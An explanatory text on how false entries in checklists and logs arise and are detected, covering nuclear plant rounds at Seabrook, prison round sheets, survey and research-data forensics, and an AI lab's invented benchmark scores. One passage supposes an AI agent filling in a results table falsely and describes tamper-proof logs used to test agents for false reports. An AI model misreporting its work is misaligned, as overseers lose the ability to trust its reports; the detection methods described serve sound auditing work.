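The simplest motive for ticking a box falsely is that the list takes longer than the time available. Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, a study of dishonesty in the US Army, cite a 2002 count which found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Even a company that trained on all 256 days would miss 41 days of the requirement, about 14 per cent, unless it could do two kinds of training at once. If its report shows 100 per cent, a reader can tell from the arithmetic alone that something is wrong, but not which sessions never took place. Nuclear operators with too little time for their rounds have also had to choose between leaving boxes blank and ticking them falsely.

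Wong and Gerras, both retired officers, found that in practice commanders could rarely report the shortfall, because the Army expected full compliance and gave units no acceptable way to admit anything less. Officers described a squad that picked its "smartest dude" to take an online course nine times, once for each member. Raters and the people they rated made up dates for counselling sessions that had never happened, taking care to avoid weekends.

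Hospital staff can get into more trouble for leaving a box empty than for ticking it falsely. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada in 2011. Several said staff marked the checklist as complete when it wasn't. One surgeon said nurses tend to tick the box, "otherwise the manager will say how come this case went ahead". Staff also complained of extra paperwork and delays, and the interviewers heard of no real consequences for skipping the checks.

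The manager's question is a sensible one. If she asks it only about blanks, though, she teaches her staff to leave none.

Some forms make the problem worse. At some of the hospitals, the form had one box for the whole checklist or one for each of its three stages, so a nurse had to decide whether a partly finished stage counted. One surgeon said that doing some part of the list was enough to call it complete. Nurses often had to tick the boxes, and so vouch for what surgeons and anaesthetists had or hadn't said. Where junior nurses found it hard to interrupt a surgeon, ticking the box must have been easier than insisting on the check.

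Habit then makes the false tick feel normal. Wong and Gerras use the term "ethical fading" for when people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. They argue that an officer who would never lie to a superior's face about a unit finishing its training will tick a box that makes the same false claim, and that each of the many forms he signs makes the next one easier. The people who read the reports often knew they were false. One staff officer in the Pentagon said that "nobody believes the data", and others there had sent in the same kind of report when they served in units.

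Neither study shows how common the practice is. Wong and Gerras spoke with scores of officers at a few bases but do not report how many admitted to what. Gagliardi and colleagues invited 607 doctors and 306 nurses, but only 22 doctors and 29 nurses took part, and people with a grievance about the checklist may have been keener to talk. The interviews do explain why an honest person might hand in a false form. Most of these people were trying to get on with the part of the job they thought mattered and saw the form as an obstacle.

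### Objections

Late records can be true, as the laboratory employee's Thursday tick for Tuesday's grading test was. Filling in boxes regardless of what happened weakens a record, but honest late entry can improve it. Suppose staff in the worked example went back at the end of the day and ticked only the 36 boxes for checks they had done but forgotten to sign. The likelihood ratio would rise slightly, from 19.6 to 20, and each of the remaining 190 blanks would mark a missed check.

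If the reader knows only that someone completed the form at the end of the day, she can't tell whether that person was honest or careless, so the ticks are weaker evidence than an honest colleague's and stronger than a careless one's. Marking the entry as late helps if the note names a particular run that she can look for, because a false note is then riskier to write than a false tick.

Most entries are probably honest, and a record that is right nine times out of ten is still useful for some purposes. A hospital can count checklists to estimate roughly how many operations it performed last year. But a reader deciding whether to open a valve or release a model needs to know which checks were missed, which is the reason for having a checklist. If staff do 999 of every 1,000 checks, she can be confident that a check was done whether or not the box is ticked. But that confidence comes from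 what she knows about the staff, and the form adds very little.

Lawyers and managers might reply that a signature is valuable even if it proves nothing about the work, because it shows who is responsible and whom to question after an accident. Liability can also make false ticks less likely, since a technician who expects to be caught has a reason to leave the box empty when nobody did the work.

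A signature deters false entries only if people believe that false signatures come to light. Wong and Gerras describe Army officers who signed so many forms, with so little prospect of anyone checking, that they came to treat signing as a way of getting through the bureaucracy. Liability can also fall on the wrong person. In the Copenhagen theatre only the nurses could tick the boxes, so a nurse's name would appear beside a check that an anaesthetist had missed. And assigning responsibility after an accident is too late to help the patient or whoever relied on the tick.

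Finally, a false record can itself be evidence. If a sheet lists a 03:00 round but film shows the officer asleep at 03:00, an investigator knows that he lied as well as slept, and she has grounds to doubt his other entries. But she needs the film to know this, because without it the sheet would support his story. In that case she might be better off with a blank sheet, which would at least make her ask where he was.

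## Comparing a record with traces its writer does not control

An inspector who doubts a log can compare it with a second record of the same events, one that the log's writer can't write or change. For example, film of a prison officer asleep at 03:00 can refute his log entry for that time. Many workplaces collect such traces for other purposes. Electronic locks log which cards open them, telephone companies keep call records for billing, and computers note when someone logs in.

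### What makes a second record independent

A second record is a useful check on the first only if someone else wrote it. A technician who notes a temperature in a logbook and later copies it into a spreadsheet has made two records, but if she invented the number, it will be in both. Even a supervisor's countersignature adds little if the supervisor signs at the end of the shift on the technician's word.

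The second record also has to be stored where the writer of the first can't alter it. If a plant's security department keeps the door log on its own computer, out of reach of the operators who walk the rounds, the log is independent evidence about those operators. It may not be for a security guard who skipped his patrol, because he or a colleague may be able to change the file.

Even an independent trace may record only part of what someone did. A door log can show that a card opened a door at 04:10, but not whether the person carrying it read the gauge inside. A missing trace can therefore be stronger evidence than a matching one. If the lock was working and no card opened the only door to a room, the 04:00 reading from that room is almost certainly invented.

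### How to reconcile two records

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same events and explaining every difference. Suppose an operator has to inspect a pump house every four hours, and its only door opens with a card. His log lists inspections at 00:10, 04:05 and 08:10. The door system recorded him entering at 00:16, 08:12 and 10:40.

The reviewer first aligns the clocks. If an alarm at 02:00 by the control room clock appears in the door system at 02:04, the door system is four minutes fast, and she subtracts four minutes from each of its times.

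She then decides how large a gap to accept between an entry and its trace. If she allows none, she will accuse honest people, because operators round their times and many write up a visit only after walking back to the control room. But a gap of four hours will let through entries for visits that nobody made. She settles on 15 minutes and lets each door record match only one line of the log, so that a single visit can't cover two inspections.

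| Log entry | Door entry, corrected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 00:10 | 00:12 | Match |
| 04:05 | None | Occurrence in question: did he inspect the pump house? |
| 08:10 | 08:08 | Match |
| None | 10:36 | Completeness in question: did he leave out a visit? |

Going down the log tests occurrence. Going down the door records tests completeness, which the log alone can't do.

The 10:36 visit may be harmless. He could have gone back for a torch, and the rules may not require him to log that. For the 04:05 entry, she checks whether the door system was working and whether anything else in the plant kept him away. If she finds no explanation, she asks him for one.

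### "SAT" at Seabrook

A comparison of this kind exposed false entries at the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire in 1992. Auxiliary operators walked five rounds every four hours, looking for leaks, stopped fans and meters outside their normal range. After an inspector visited that March, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1992) reported that each round covered about 40 to 50 items on a form of four or five large pages. Much of the "roving" round was outdoors, where the form was awkward to carry and could get wet, so operators usually did that round from memory and filled in the form back in the control room.

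About two and a half years earlier, two technicians at the plant had falsified a safety check. Managers responded by telling supervisors to verify a sample of their staff's work every quarter, and let them choose the method. On 1 March 1992 one shift superintendent compared the roving round sheets with the security department's computer record of card-key entries. An operator had written "SAT", for satisfactory, beside areas his card had not opened. When the superintendent questioned him, the operator confirmed that he had not entered them. Door records for the previous day showed more missed areas.

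The company that ran the plant set up a review team, which by 5 March had found 23 people who had missed at least one area on their roving rounds in January and February. New Hampshire Yankee's *Operations Department Assessment* (1992) describes the team's method. The team checked only areas that people could enter or leave by a single door. Two members independently went through the records for each door and then resolved their differences, sometimes with the help of a third person. The team also read the operators' journals and the plant's journals for events that could have prevented a round.

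The team extended its search back to March 1990, when the plant received its full-power licence. It found six missed checks that the licence required, five of them on the enclosure around a water storage tank. The licence required a check of the enclosure every 12 hours, and the operators' rounds included one every four hours, so an operator usually had to skip three rounds in a row to break the licence condition. Operators did so at least twice in 1991.

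The earliest of the six missed checks dated from 25 August 1990, so evidence of missed rounds had been on the security department's computer for about 18 months before anyone compared it with the sheets. Supervisors had done their quarterly checks, but New Hampshire Yankee found that these had not always focused on the routine, tedious jobs the procedure was meant to cover. The team also checked the door records for senior executives, whom the president had told to tour the plant regularly, and found that they had not done so as he intended.

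By early April the company had suspended 13 people. Three of them had resigned and it had dismissed one. The company concluded that the plant had remained safe throughout. It had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the NRC's inspector also thought that most items on the rounds had only minor safety significance.

### Other plants

NRC's *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992), a notice sent to every US nuclear plant that April, reported what other plants found when they checked. Random checks at the Haddam Neck plant had so far found no discrepancies. At Millstone, several equipment operators had logged inspections they did not complete, and the company extended its checks to all equipment operators. Oyster Creek's managers were already making random comparisons between door records and logged rounds, and had found several operators who falsified their logs.

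Door records can't catch every kind of false entry. The same notice reported that two technicians at the Vogtle plant had not followed the procedure for testing part of the reactor's shutdown system and had made up the calibration data. Technicians can make up data while standing beside the instrument, so a door record showing that they were in the right room would not rule out fabrication.

NRC then had its inspectors check plants across the country. NRC's *Verification of Plant Records* (1993) reported at least one discrepancy between door records and logs at about 30 sites. The letter doesn't give the number of entries checked, so a reader can't work out how common false entries were. NRC warned against comparing plants, because some had far more card-controlled doors than others and some companies had greatly enlarged their samples after finding a first discrepancy. A plant that checked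 more entries could therefore look worse. Radiation protection technicians and contractors on fire watch had also made incomplete or inaccurate records.

The inspections turned up problems with the rounds themselves. At one plant, managers found that operators couldn't reasonably finish in the time allowed, partly because they had to keep putting on and taking off protective clothing at the edge of radiation areas. At several others, operators who had to make two tours in a shift did the first thoroughly and the second much less so. NRC sent a notice of violation to every company with false logs but fined none of them, because the companies had found the problems themselves or in checks prompted by its 1992 notice, and had disciplined those responsible.

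The NRC's warning did not end the practice. According to a statement quoted by Paradies, an NRC investigation completed in August 2017 found that the 13 operators who "gun-decked" their logs had, over three months, entered data in an electronic log for rounds they had not completed. Replacing paper with software doesn't help much if operators can enter satisfactory readings without doing the rounds.

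AP's *Nuke commission says radiation worker falsified records* (2017) reported that a radiation technician at the closed Vermont Yankee plant failed to test night-shift workers for exposure between January and September 2016 and falsified the records. The workers did get tested on nights when a second technician was on duty. A colleague who can see whether the work is done may prevent a false entry that a door log would only reveal later.

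Seabrook already routinely checked its fire patrols' written logs against electronic records. At each location, the patrol plugged a portable data collector into a fixed station, which created an electronic record of the visit. The fire brigade leader compared the two records when the watch ended. Patrols used the system for more than 99 per cent of checks during normal operation.

### Counts and rounds at the Metropolitan Correctional Center

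Video helped expose false records at the Metropolitan Correctional Center, a federal prison in New York. At about 06:30 on 10 August 2019, staff bringing breakfast to its Special Housing Unit found Jeffrey Epstein hanged in his cell. The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. Staff had to walk each of the unit's six tiers twice an hour to check on inmates, and to count everyone in the unit at fixed times.

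A correctional officer completed and signed more than 75 entries on round sheets for rounds between midnight and 06:30 that no one had made, according to *Investigation and Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Custody* (2023), a report by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General. She said that she had initialled the sheets at the start of the shift. She and the colleague on duty with her also signed slips for counts at midnight, 03:00 and 05:00 that never took place.

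The prison's recording system had partly failed on 29 July, so only one camera in the area was recording, and its picture was poor. The camera did not show Epstein's cell door, but it covered the common area and would have recorded anyone going from there to his tier. It recorded nobody doing so between about 22:40 and 06:30. Investigators also had records from the unit's computers showing searches during the night for furniture and motorcycle sales and for sports news. Both employees admitted doing no rounds or counts after midnight.

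Checking the earlier 22:00 count required finer timing. The officer said she had carried it out alone, and the video showed someone, apparently her, walking the tiers between 22:29 and 22:36. But every unit had reported its count to the control centre by 22:30, so the DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that she was probably making a round instead. An overlap of about a minute would be weak evidence on its own, because a small difference between the clocks could reverse the order of events. The other employee who had signed the count slip also said that nobody had done the count.

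The count slips also show how a comparison can fail if the two records share a source. The control centre checked each unit's slip against the prison roster before it cleared a count. Staff filled in the slips from a list of the inmates they believed to be present. An inmate had left the unit that afternoon, but the roster still placed him there, so the 22:00 slip and the roster agreed on 73 when the real number was 72. A lieutenant noticed the error during the midnight count and corrected the roster. The 03:00 and 05:00 slips then gave the correct figure of 72, although nobody had done those counts either.

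The round sheets customarily hung at the far end of each tier, so an officer had to walk past the cells to sign them. That night the sheets were at the officers' desk. Prosecutors charged the two employees with falsifying records, but the charges were dismissed after both fulfilled deferred prosecution agreements. Fortune (2023) reported that, after the Inspector General's report, the prisons bureau said it would review video to check that officers were making their rounds in restrictive housing.

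### When the trace is wrong

Electronic traces can also contain errors. At Seabrook, the door records for the fuel storage building had a gap. The security department explained that the door had been "posted" at the time and supplied a handwritten entry log, which the team used instead. Without that log, the team might have concluded that operators had skipped the building for the whole period. A reviewer can also miss a visit to an area with several doors if the operator entered by one the reviewer hasn't checked. When two people enter on one card, a real visit goes unrecorded, and when someone lends a card to a colleague, the door records can make an invented visit look real.

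A missing trace is not evidence if the recording equipment wasn't working. At the New York prison, a round made out of view of the one working camera would have looked the same in the footage as a skipped round. Investigators could rely on the empty footage of the stairs only because they knew that the camera was recording and that staff had to pass it.

A small error rate matters when the reviewer checks thousands of entries. Suppose 31 operators each make all 200 of their required visits to card-controlled areas in two months, and the card readers fail to record one visit in 200. Each operator will have one false mismatch on average, and about 20 of the 31 will have at least one. But the chance that a particular operator has six or more is only about 1 in 1,700. Reviewers who treat every mismatch as a lie will therefore accuse most of an honest workforce. They will rarely make that mistake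 if they concentrate on people with many mismatches.

That calculation assumes that errors are random, and often they aren't. A broken reader may lose every entry at one door for a week. Grouping the mismatches helps distinguish equipment faults, which cluster around a door or a date, from skipped rounds, which cluster around particular people. Seabrook's team sorted four months of data by name, date, day, time and location, and found that the individual operator was by far the strongest factor. After suspending several operators, the company also asked its security manager for the system's error rates, including any empirical evidence on the readers.

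The next operators it suspended had each missed at least six items in two months. Cases with fewer mismatches were less clear. Of four licensed reactor operators with at least one missed item, managers cleared two after interviewing them. They withdrew a control room operator's written warning after more analysis, then reprimanded him when newer data arrived.

### What a mismatch shows about intent

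Once a reviewer has ruled out a fault in the trace, she knows that the logged visit didn't take place, but not what the operator was thinking when he logged it. New Hampshire Yankee interviewed 29 current and former auxiliary operators and sorted them into three groups. Some had knowingly skipped parts of their rounds and signed for them anyway. Others had persuaded themselves that certain equipment, often equipment that was shut down, did not need checking every time, or had forgotten an area. The rest had completed their rounds. The company acknowledged that these judgements were subjective.

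The middle group is the hardest to classify because the door log is identical whether the operator made an honest error or fabricated the entry. An operator who writes up about 40 items from memory makes an honest error if he signs for a building he meant to visit but was called away from. If he decided that the building could wait and wrote "SAT" anyway, he fabricated the entry, even if he thought he was using his time well.

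Some operators at other plants thought that a signature meant only that somebody had done the round, not necessarily the person signing. At Seabrook, several operators said they took procedures more seriously than logs. Most of those interviewed had heard about the two technicians who resigned over falsified records in 1989, but they didn't think their own log-keeping could count as falsification.

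Repeated mismatches are better evidence of intent than a single one. According to NRC's inspector, the company's review team at Seabrook found that the same seven people accounted for most of the missed inspections, and that the pattern went back at least a year. Detailed entries can also be stronger evidence, since a numerical temperature for a room that nobody entered is harder to explain as a slip than a tick in a long column. An admission can settle the question of intent, as it did at the prison, where one employee said he knew the count slips were false when he signed them.

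A manager deciding whether to dismiss someone needs to know all this, but an engineer using the log to judge whether a tank enclosure is intact needs to know only that nobody inspected it.

### Traces of 40 tasks that nobody ran

The laboratory that ran 160 of its 200 test tasks and invented scores for the rest has no door log, but running a task on an AI model also leaves traces. Suppose each task takes 30 minutes on one machine in a rented data centre, so the 40 missing tasks would have needed 20 machine-hours. Suppose also that an outside company's model marks each answer and the company charges for every request.

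| Trace | Who keeps it | What it would show if nobody ran the 40 tasks | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler log | The laboratory's computing team | No jobs for those tasks | Staff ran them on another machine |
| Data centre usage | The cloud company | 80 machine-hours instead of 100 | Failed or repeated runs made up the difference |
| Requests to the marking model | The outside company | 160 requests instead of 200 | Staff marked some answers twice |
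| File times and backups | The laboratory | Scores that appeared while the machines were idle | Someone copied or rebuilt the file |

Totals are the weakest of these traces. If staff marked 40 of the real answers again while fixing a bug in the prompt, the bill would cover 200 requests, and a reviewer who checked only the total would see nothing wrong. A list of requests with times and task identifiers would show the repeats. The reviewer would then match the requests with the scores one to one, as the operator's log was matched with the door records.

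A file's modification time is poor evidence on its own. The employee who invented the scores can often reset it with an ordinary command, and an honest engineer who rebuilt the table from saved transcripts would also leave a late date. A backup made by another team is more useful. If the backup from 17:00 on Thursday holds 160 scores and the one from 23:00 holds 200, then 40 scores entered the file during those six hours. If the scheduler log shows no test jobs in that window, the reviewer can ask the employee where he ran the tasks and then request that machine's records. He might have run them on a workstation earlier in the week, but that machine should then have traces too.

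Whether these traces are independent depends on who might have falsified the record. For the laboratory's manager, the scheduler log is good evidence if the employee can't edit it. A regulator who doubts the whole laboratory can't rely on that log, because the laboratory controls both it and the scores. She would do better to get the usage records directly from the cloud company and the marking model's provider, since a laboratory that altered its scores could also alter its copy of an invoice. If an AI agent had filled in the table, the reviewer would need a log that the agent couldn't write to. Researchers use such logs when they test agents for false reports.

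The same records can also help reveal runs that a laboratory left out of its report. If the data centre's bill covers 500 machine-hours and the laboratory reports a single run of 200 tasks, about 400 hours are unexplained. The laboratory may have used them for debugging, or for four more full runs whose scores it did not report.

An employee who knows about the comparison can try to fake the traces. He could start 40 jobs that do nothing, much as an operator could open a door with his card and walk away. The scheduler would then list 200 jobs, but 40 of them would last a few seconds instead of half an hour. To make the empty jobs look normal, he would have to keep the machines busy for 20 hours and send the marking model 40 answers of plausible length, which would take about as long as running the tasks.

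## Signs of fabrication inside the record itself

A regulator who doubts the laboratory's 200 scores can ask the cloud company for its usage records, but if the company has deleted them, she has only the log. She can still check the digits, the scatter of the results, the file's history and the timing of the entries for patterns that honest work rarely produces. Each check depends on knowing what an honest record looks like, and most mistakes come from getting that wrong.

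### Last digits

A pump's pressure might range from 380 to 460 over a month. The first digits carry information about the pump, but the last is close to random, so over a few hundred readings each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about equally often. Someone inventing the readings thinks about whether 430 is believable and pays little attention to the last digit. Some people fall back on round numbers, while others avoid them because 437 looks more like a measurement than 440.

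The chi-square test measures how far a log departs from an even spread. In a log of 200 readings, an inspector expects 20 of each digit. For each digit, she squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the ten results.

| Last digit | Readings | Expected | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 20 | 28.8 |
| 5 | 36 | 20 | 12.8 |
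| Each of the other eight | 15 | 20 | 1.25 (10 for all eight) |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 51.6 |

If the last digits are random, the total exceeds 16.9 in 5 per cent of logs, so 16.9 is the usual threshold. A total of 51.6 or more would occur by chance in about one in 19 million logs.

That rules out luck, but an honest operator reading a dial could still have produced the pattern. Someone who reads a needle by eye, between marks ten units apart, will often settle for the nearest mark or the halfway point, and the 0s and 5s contribute 41.6 of the 51.6. The inspector should therefore compare the log with other operators' readings from the same gauge. If 40 per cent of their readings also end in 0 or 5, this log is ordinary. If their final digits are evenly spread, or the instrument has a digital display, she has a better reason to ask questions.

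The other eight digits each appear 15 times in the table to keep the sum simple, but such equal counts would also be suspicious in a real log. There, 120 readings would divide exactly equally among eight digits only about once in three million times. Rounding can explain the 0s and 5s, but it wouldn't even out the rest.

A sailor who gundecks a log by copying the previous hour's readings would pass a last-digit test, because the copied digits are as random as the originals. The test is also useless for readings from a fridge that stays between 3.8 and 4.2 degrees, because only five last digits are possible. With fewer than about 50 readings, the expected counts are too small for the usual threshold to be reliable.

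Arithmetic alone can expose some false averages. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper about wrong numbers in papers by AI agents, describes the GRIM test, which flags averages that are impossible given the sample size. If 25 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 0.04, so it can be 3.44 or 3.48 but not 3.45.

The same reasoning applies to AI scores. On 200 tasks marked pass or fail, each task is worth half a percentage point, so a single run that counts every task cannot score 61.3 per cent. That score is possible if one task crashed and the staff left it out, since 122 passes out of 199 is 61.3 per cent, or if the score is an average over several runs.

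Another check in the same paper shows how often honest people fail such tests. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one by chance alone. The statcheck program recalculates p-values from the figures reported alongside them. Researchers ran it on roughly 250,000 p-values in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. It's unlikely that half of those papers contain fabricated results, so most of the inconsistencies are probably typing or rounding errors.

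### Results that are too alike

People who invent results often make them vary too little. Suppose an interviewer hands in ten batches of 100 interviews each from a town where half the households own a car. The numbers of car owners in his batches are 49, 50, 51, 50, 52, 48, 50, 51, 49 and 50. In honest random samples, more than a third of the batches should differ from 50 by at least five, but none of his differs by more than two.

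A version of the chi-square test measures this, though here the warning sign is a very small total rather than a large one, as it was in the digit test. The squared distances from 50 add up to 12. Dividing by 25, the variance of an honest batch, gives 0.48, whereas ten honest batches give 10 on average. Honest batches would produce a total this low less than once in 100,000 times.

Survey researchers look for similar signs that interviewers have made up answers. Invented answers tend to vary less than real ones, and two invented interviews may agree on nearly every question. An honest interviewer who works on a single housing estate can produce the same pattern, because neighbours often have similar incomes and habits.

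John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, applied the idea to clinical trials. When researchers assign patients to groups at random, the groups differ slightly in characteristics such as age and weight. Carlisle's method calculates a p-value for each of these differences. If the data are genuine, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster near 1 means that the groups are more alike than random assignment would make them. This can happen innocently if the trial was designed to balance the groups. Related characteristics such as height and weight can also distort the result if the method treats them as independent, because it then counts the same coincidence twice.

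Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, developed a test that checks whether the standard deviations of different groups are too similar. He simulates thousands of samples without fabrication and counts how often their standard deviations are at least as close together as the published ones. The test can mislead if the simulation leaves out something that limits the spread in the real data, such as a rating scale on which nearly everyone chooses the top score.

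In 2021 Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog Data Colada, sent Harvard Business School a report on four studies co-authored by Francesca Gino, then a professor there. They believed they had found fraud in them. In one study, 599 people each wrote about their hopes, their duties or the previous day. They then read about a networking event and rated, on seven items, how dirty, wrong or inauthentic it made them feel. Gino and her co-authors predicted the highest ratings from people who wrote about duties and the lowest from people who wrote about hopes.

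The bloggers had only the posted data, and the ratings looked odd. In the duties group, too few people had given the lowest rating on all seven items, and too many had given all 2s or all 3s. In the hopes group, too many had given all 1s. The bloggers guessed that someone had raised low ratings in the duties group and lowered high ones in the hopes group.

*Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) checks the guess against Harvard's investigation report, which the lawsuit made public. The investigators compared the posted file with the data on the survey platform and found 104 rows with different ratings. In the duties group, 58 people's all-1s had become all-2s, 18 had become all-3s, and 12 other rows had risen further. In the hopes group, 16 rows had gone from high values to very low ones. The altered ratings replaced real answers, so this is falsification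 in the sense used earlier, but a reader with only the posted file faces the same problem as with an invented record.

The participants had also described the event in their own words. Participant 538 wrote that it made them feel "dirty", but the posted file gave them the lowest possible "dirty" rating. On the survey platform, all seven of their ratings were 7s. Across the 104 rows, worse posted ratings appeared beside more positive words. Someone who changes one column can easily forget to change the others, so comparing answers that should agree is often more informative than studying one column alone.

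Gino denies ever falsifying or fabricating data. She has suggested that someone with access to her survey account may have changed the version on the platform, which would make the posted file the genuine one. Simmons replies that this person would then have had to replace nonsensical answers with sensible ones.

Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims in her lawsuit, as Chavez (2026) reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*. Gino has asked him to reconsider his ruling on the breach-of-contract claim, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*.

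### Calculation order in a spreadsheet

Files can contain traces of their history that the person editing them never sees. A modern Excel spreadsheet is a zip archive of smaller files. One of them, calcChain.xml, lists the cells that contain formulas in the order Excel calculates them.

Suppose someone types the numbers 1 to 10 in column B and beside each one enters a formula that multiplies it by 7. The calculation list then runs down the rows in order. If she later moves row 7 to row 12, its formula stays between those of rows 6 and 8 in the list, so anyone who opens the list can see where the row used to be.

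Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, used this on another of the four studies. It tested whether people cheat less if they sign an honesty pledge at the top of a form instead of the bottom. In 2010, 101 participants solved puzzles for money and reported their own scores and travel costs. The posted spreadsheet was almost perfectly sorted by group and then by participant number, except for eight rows that they flagged as duplicated or out of sequence. Those eight rows alone showed a very large effect in the predicted direction.

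They then looked up the six out-of-sequence rows in the calculation list. One of them, row 70, held participant 7, in the sign-at-the-bottom group. In the list, its formulas came between those of rows 3 and 4, which held participants 3 and 10 from the control group, who signed nothing. Participant 7 would belong there if the row had started in the control group and someone had moved it.

| Participant | Group in the posted file | Neighbours in the calculation list | Neighbours' group |
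|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Signed at the bottom | 3 and 10 | Control |
| 12 | Signed at the top | 8 and 13 | Signed at the bottom |
| 51 | Signed at the top | 50 and 53 | Control |
| 52 | Signed at the bottom | 50 and 53 | Control |
| 91 | Signed at the bottom | 90 and 92 | Signed at the bottom |

The sixth row was harder to trace. Moving participant 91 within the same group changed no result, and the bloggers admitted they might not fully understand the move.

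In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, posted on her website Francesca v. Harvard, Gino responds that the calculation list can get out of order harmlessly when someone drags a formula down a column or sorts the data, or when Excel rearranges the list to calculate faster. But copying and pasting a row leaves no trace in the list, so the list can miss real tampering. By her count, 67 of the 101 rows had at least one formula out of order, and the rate was no higher among the ten rows she considered duplicated or out of sequence (6 of 10) than among the rest (61 of 91). She thinks assistants probably typed in the data from stacks of paper forms, some of them in the wrong order.

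Her count shows that an out-of-order formula is weak evidence on its own. It doesn't explain why five of the six rows had neighbours in the list whose participant numbers fitted theirs. Some fits could happen by chance in a badly disordered list, but five would be a lot. Neither argument can establish who made the changes or why.

The research assistant's original files gave much stronger evidence. According to The Harvard Crimson, a forensic firm found 11 observations in the published study that were missing from those files, including all eight that the bloggers had flagged. There are about 200 billion ways to pick 8 rows out of 101, and only 165 of those stay within a given set of 11. The chance that eight rows picked at random would all be among the 11 is about one in a billion, the figure the bloggers gave. Their method had picked out altered data, but it missed three of the 11 observations.

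Calculation order is no help with a file that has no formulas. Saving the data as plain text removes the record of that order, and an honest researcher may do this so that others can open the file. A missing record is therefore not suspicious by itself.

### Names, saves and dates

Other metadata can also mislead. Data Colada's *Fake data* reports that three spreadsheets a researcher received in 2006, containing data for a well-known article on deadlines, were each "last saved" by the user "Dan Ariely", who co-wrote the article. But that field shows the name on the software account, which others may use, so it can't identify the person who saved the file. Hochman (2023), in *RE: Advanced Hindsight*, an e-mail to Simonsohn, recalled that some people in Ariely's lab used a copy of Office installed under Ariely's name. He wrote this three years before the posts about the deadlines article, so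 his e-mail isn't a response to them.

A file's save history may not show whether its content changed. Experts who examined a security video from the prison where Epstein died found that someone had saved the file at least four times in 23 minutes on 23 May 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Metadata Reveals Epstein Security Video Was Edited, Wired Finds* (2025). The metadata also named two source videos, but it doesn't show whether anyone changed the footage before each save.

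Two dates for the same file are more useful when one should never be earlier than the other. In October 2023 Gino announced that she had found a spreadsheet from the honesty-pledge study that matched the published results. Harvard alleges that she fabricated it. Simonsohn (2026), in *Metadata Falsificada*, explains the reasoning of Julian Ackert, Harvard's forensic expert. Excel records the date of the last save inside the file, and the Mac operating system keeps its own date in its file catalogue. Saving updates both dates, but copying updates only the operating system's, so the operating system's date can be later than Excel's but not earlier.

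For this file, Excel's date was 23 September 2023 and the operating system's was 17 July 2010. Ackert concluded that someone had moved the operating system's date back by hand. Opening and saving an old file in 2023 could innocently have produced the Excel date, but it would not explain why the operating system's date was 13 years earlier.

Ackert also had evidence from outside the file. The laptop's system log showed that someone opened the laptop on 23 September, connected a USB drive one minute later, and copied the file from the drive 18 seconds after that. Harvard's 2021 copy of the laptop held a different file with the same name in the same folder.

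Harvard's defamation claim against Gino includes the allegation that she backdated a file, as Byrne reported in *Claiming Francesca Gino Falsified Evidence, Harvard Sues Her For Defamation* (2025). She denies this and says she found a genuine file in the summer of 2023, among materials from her former office.

A forger who knows about both dates can make them agree, so this check catches only people who change one and forget the other.

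### Entries written too fast

If entry times are reliable, an inspector can check whether the gaps between entries leave enough time for the work. Perfectly regular gaps can also suggest fabrication, because people don't work at perfectly regular intervals. If each task takes half an hour but 40 test scores were added to the laboratory's file within two minutes, the laboratory should explain how that happened.

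Records written at nearly the same time may have a good explanation. Forty machines working in parallel would finish 40 tasks at about the same time, and some software writes all its results at the end of a run. A hospital tablet that loses its connection may send a whole morning's observations at noon. Inspect records when each task started and finished, which would help distinguish work done at the same time from results that were only saved together. It wouldn't expose a forger who invented believable start and finish times.

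Identical intervals between entries also need careful interpretation. Suppose an operator logs eight hourly rounds, all exactly on the hour. If he is equally likely to reach the gauge at any minute from five before the hour to five past, the chance of eight exact hours is (1/11)⁸, or about 1 in 214 million. So he almost certainly didn't write down the real times. He may have rounded them, like the operator in MHRA's example who did a check at 10:04 and wrote 10:00. Automatic loggers also take readings at identical intervals, so in their records an irregular gap needs investigating.

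There is little to test in a record that doesn't show when each entry was made. The New York prison officer initialled more than 75 entries in advance, but nothing on a paper sheet shows that they were all written together. People also learn which dates look wrong, and the Army officers who invented counselling sessions avoided weekends.

Timing also narrows down who could have changed the data in the honesty-pledge case. According to Ackert's timeline, the research assistant e-mailed Gino on the afternoon of Friday 16 July 2010, after finishing the study. Gino saved the data at 18:43 on Saturday. At 16:30 on Sunday she sent her co-authors results from a version with 101 participants instead of 98 and many changed values. Simonsohn argues that the time between saving the data and sending the results, less than 22 hours, was too short for anyone else to have made the changes.

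Analysing 98 rows in an afternoon would be normal, so the interval counts against Gino only because the two versions of the data differ. Nine days after Gino sent out those results, the assistant sent her the data again, still without the anomalies. Ackert considers it implausible that the assistant would have kept using the original data if she had helped to alter them.

### A test that flags 65 logs, of which 16 are fabricated

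Suppose an inspector has 1,000 logs, 20 of them fabricated. Her test flags 80 per cent of the fabricated logs (its sensitivity) and 5 per cent of the honest ones (its false alarm rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated logs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest logs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flagged logs, about 25 per cent, are fabricated. The test is still useful because it raises the probability that a flagged log is fabricated from 2 to about 25 per cent and cuts the number of logs to examine from 1,000 to 65. But if the inspector treats a flag as proof, she will accuse 49 honest people.

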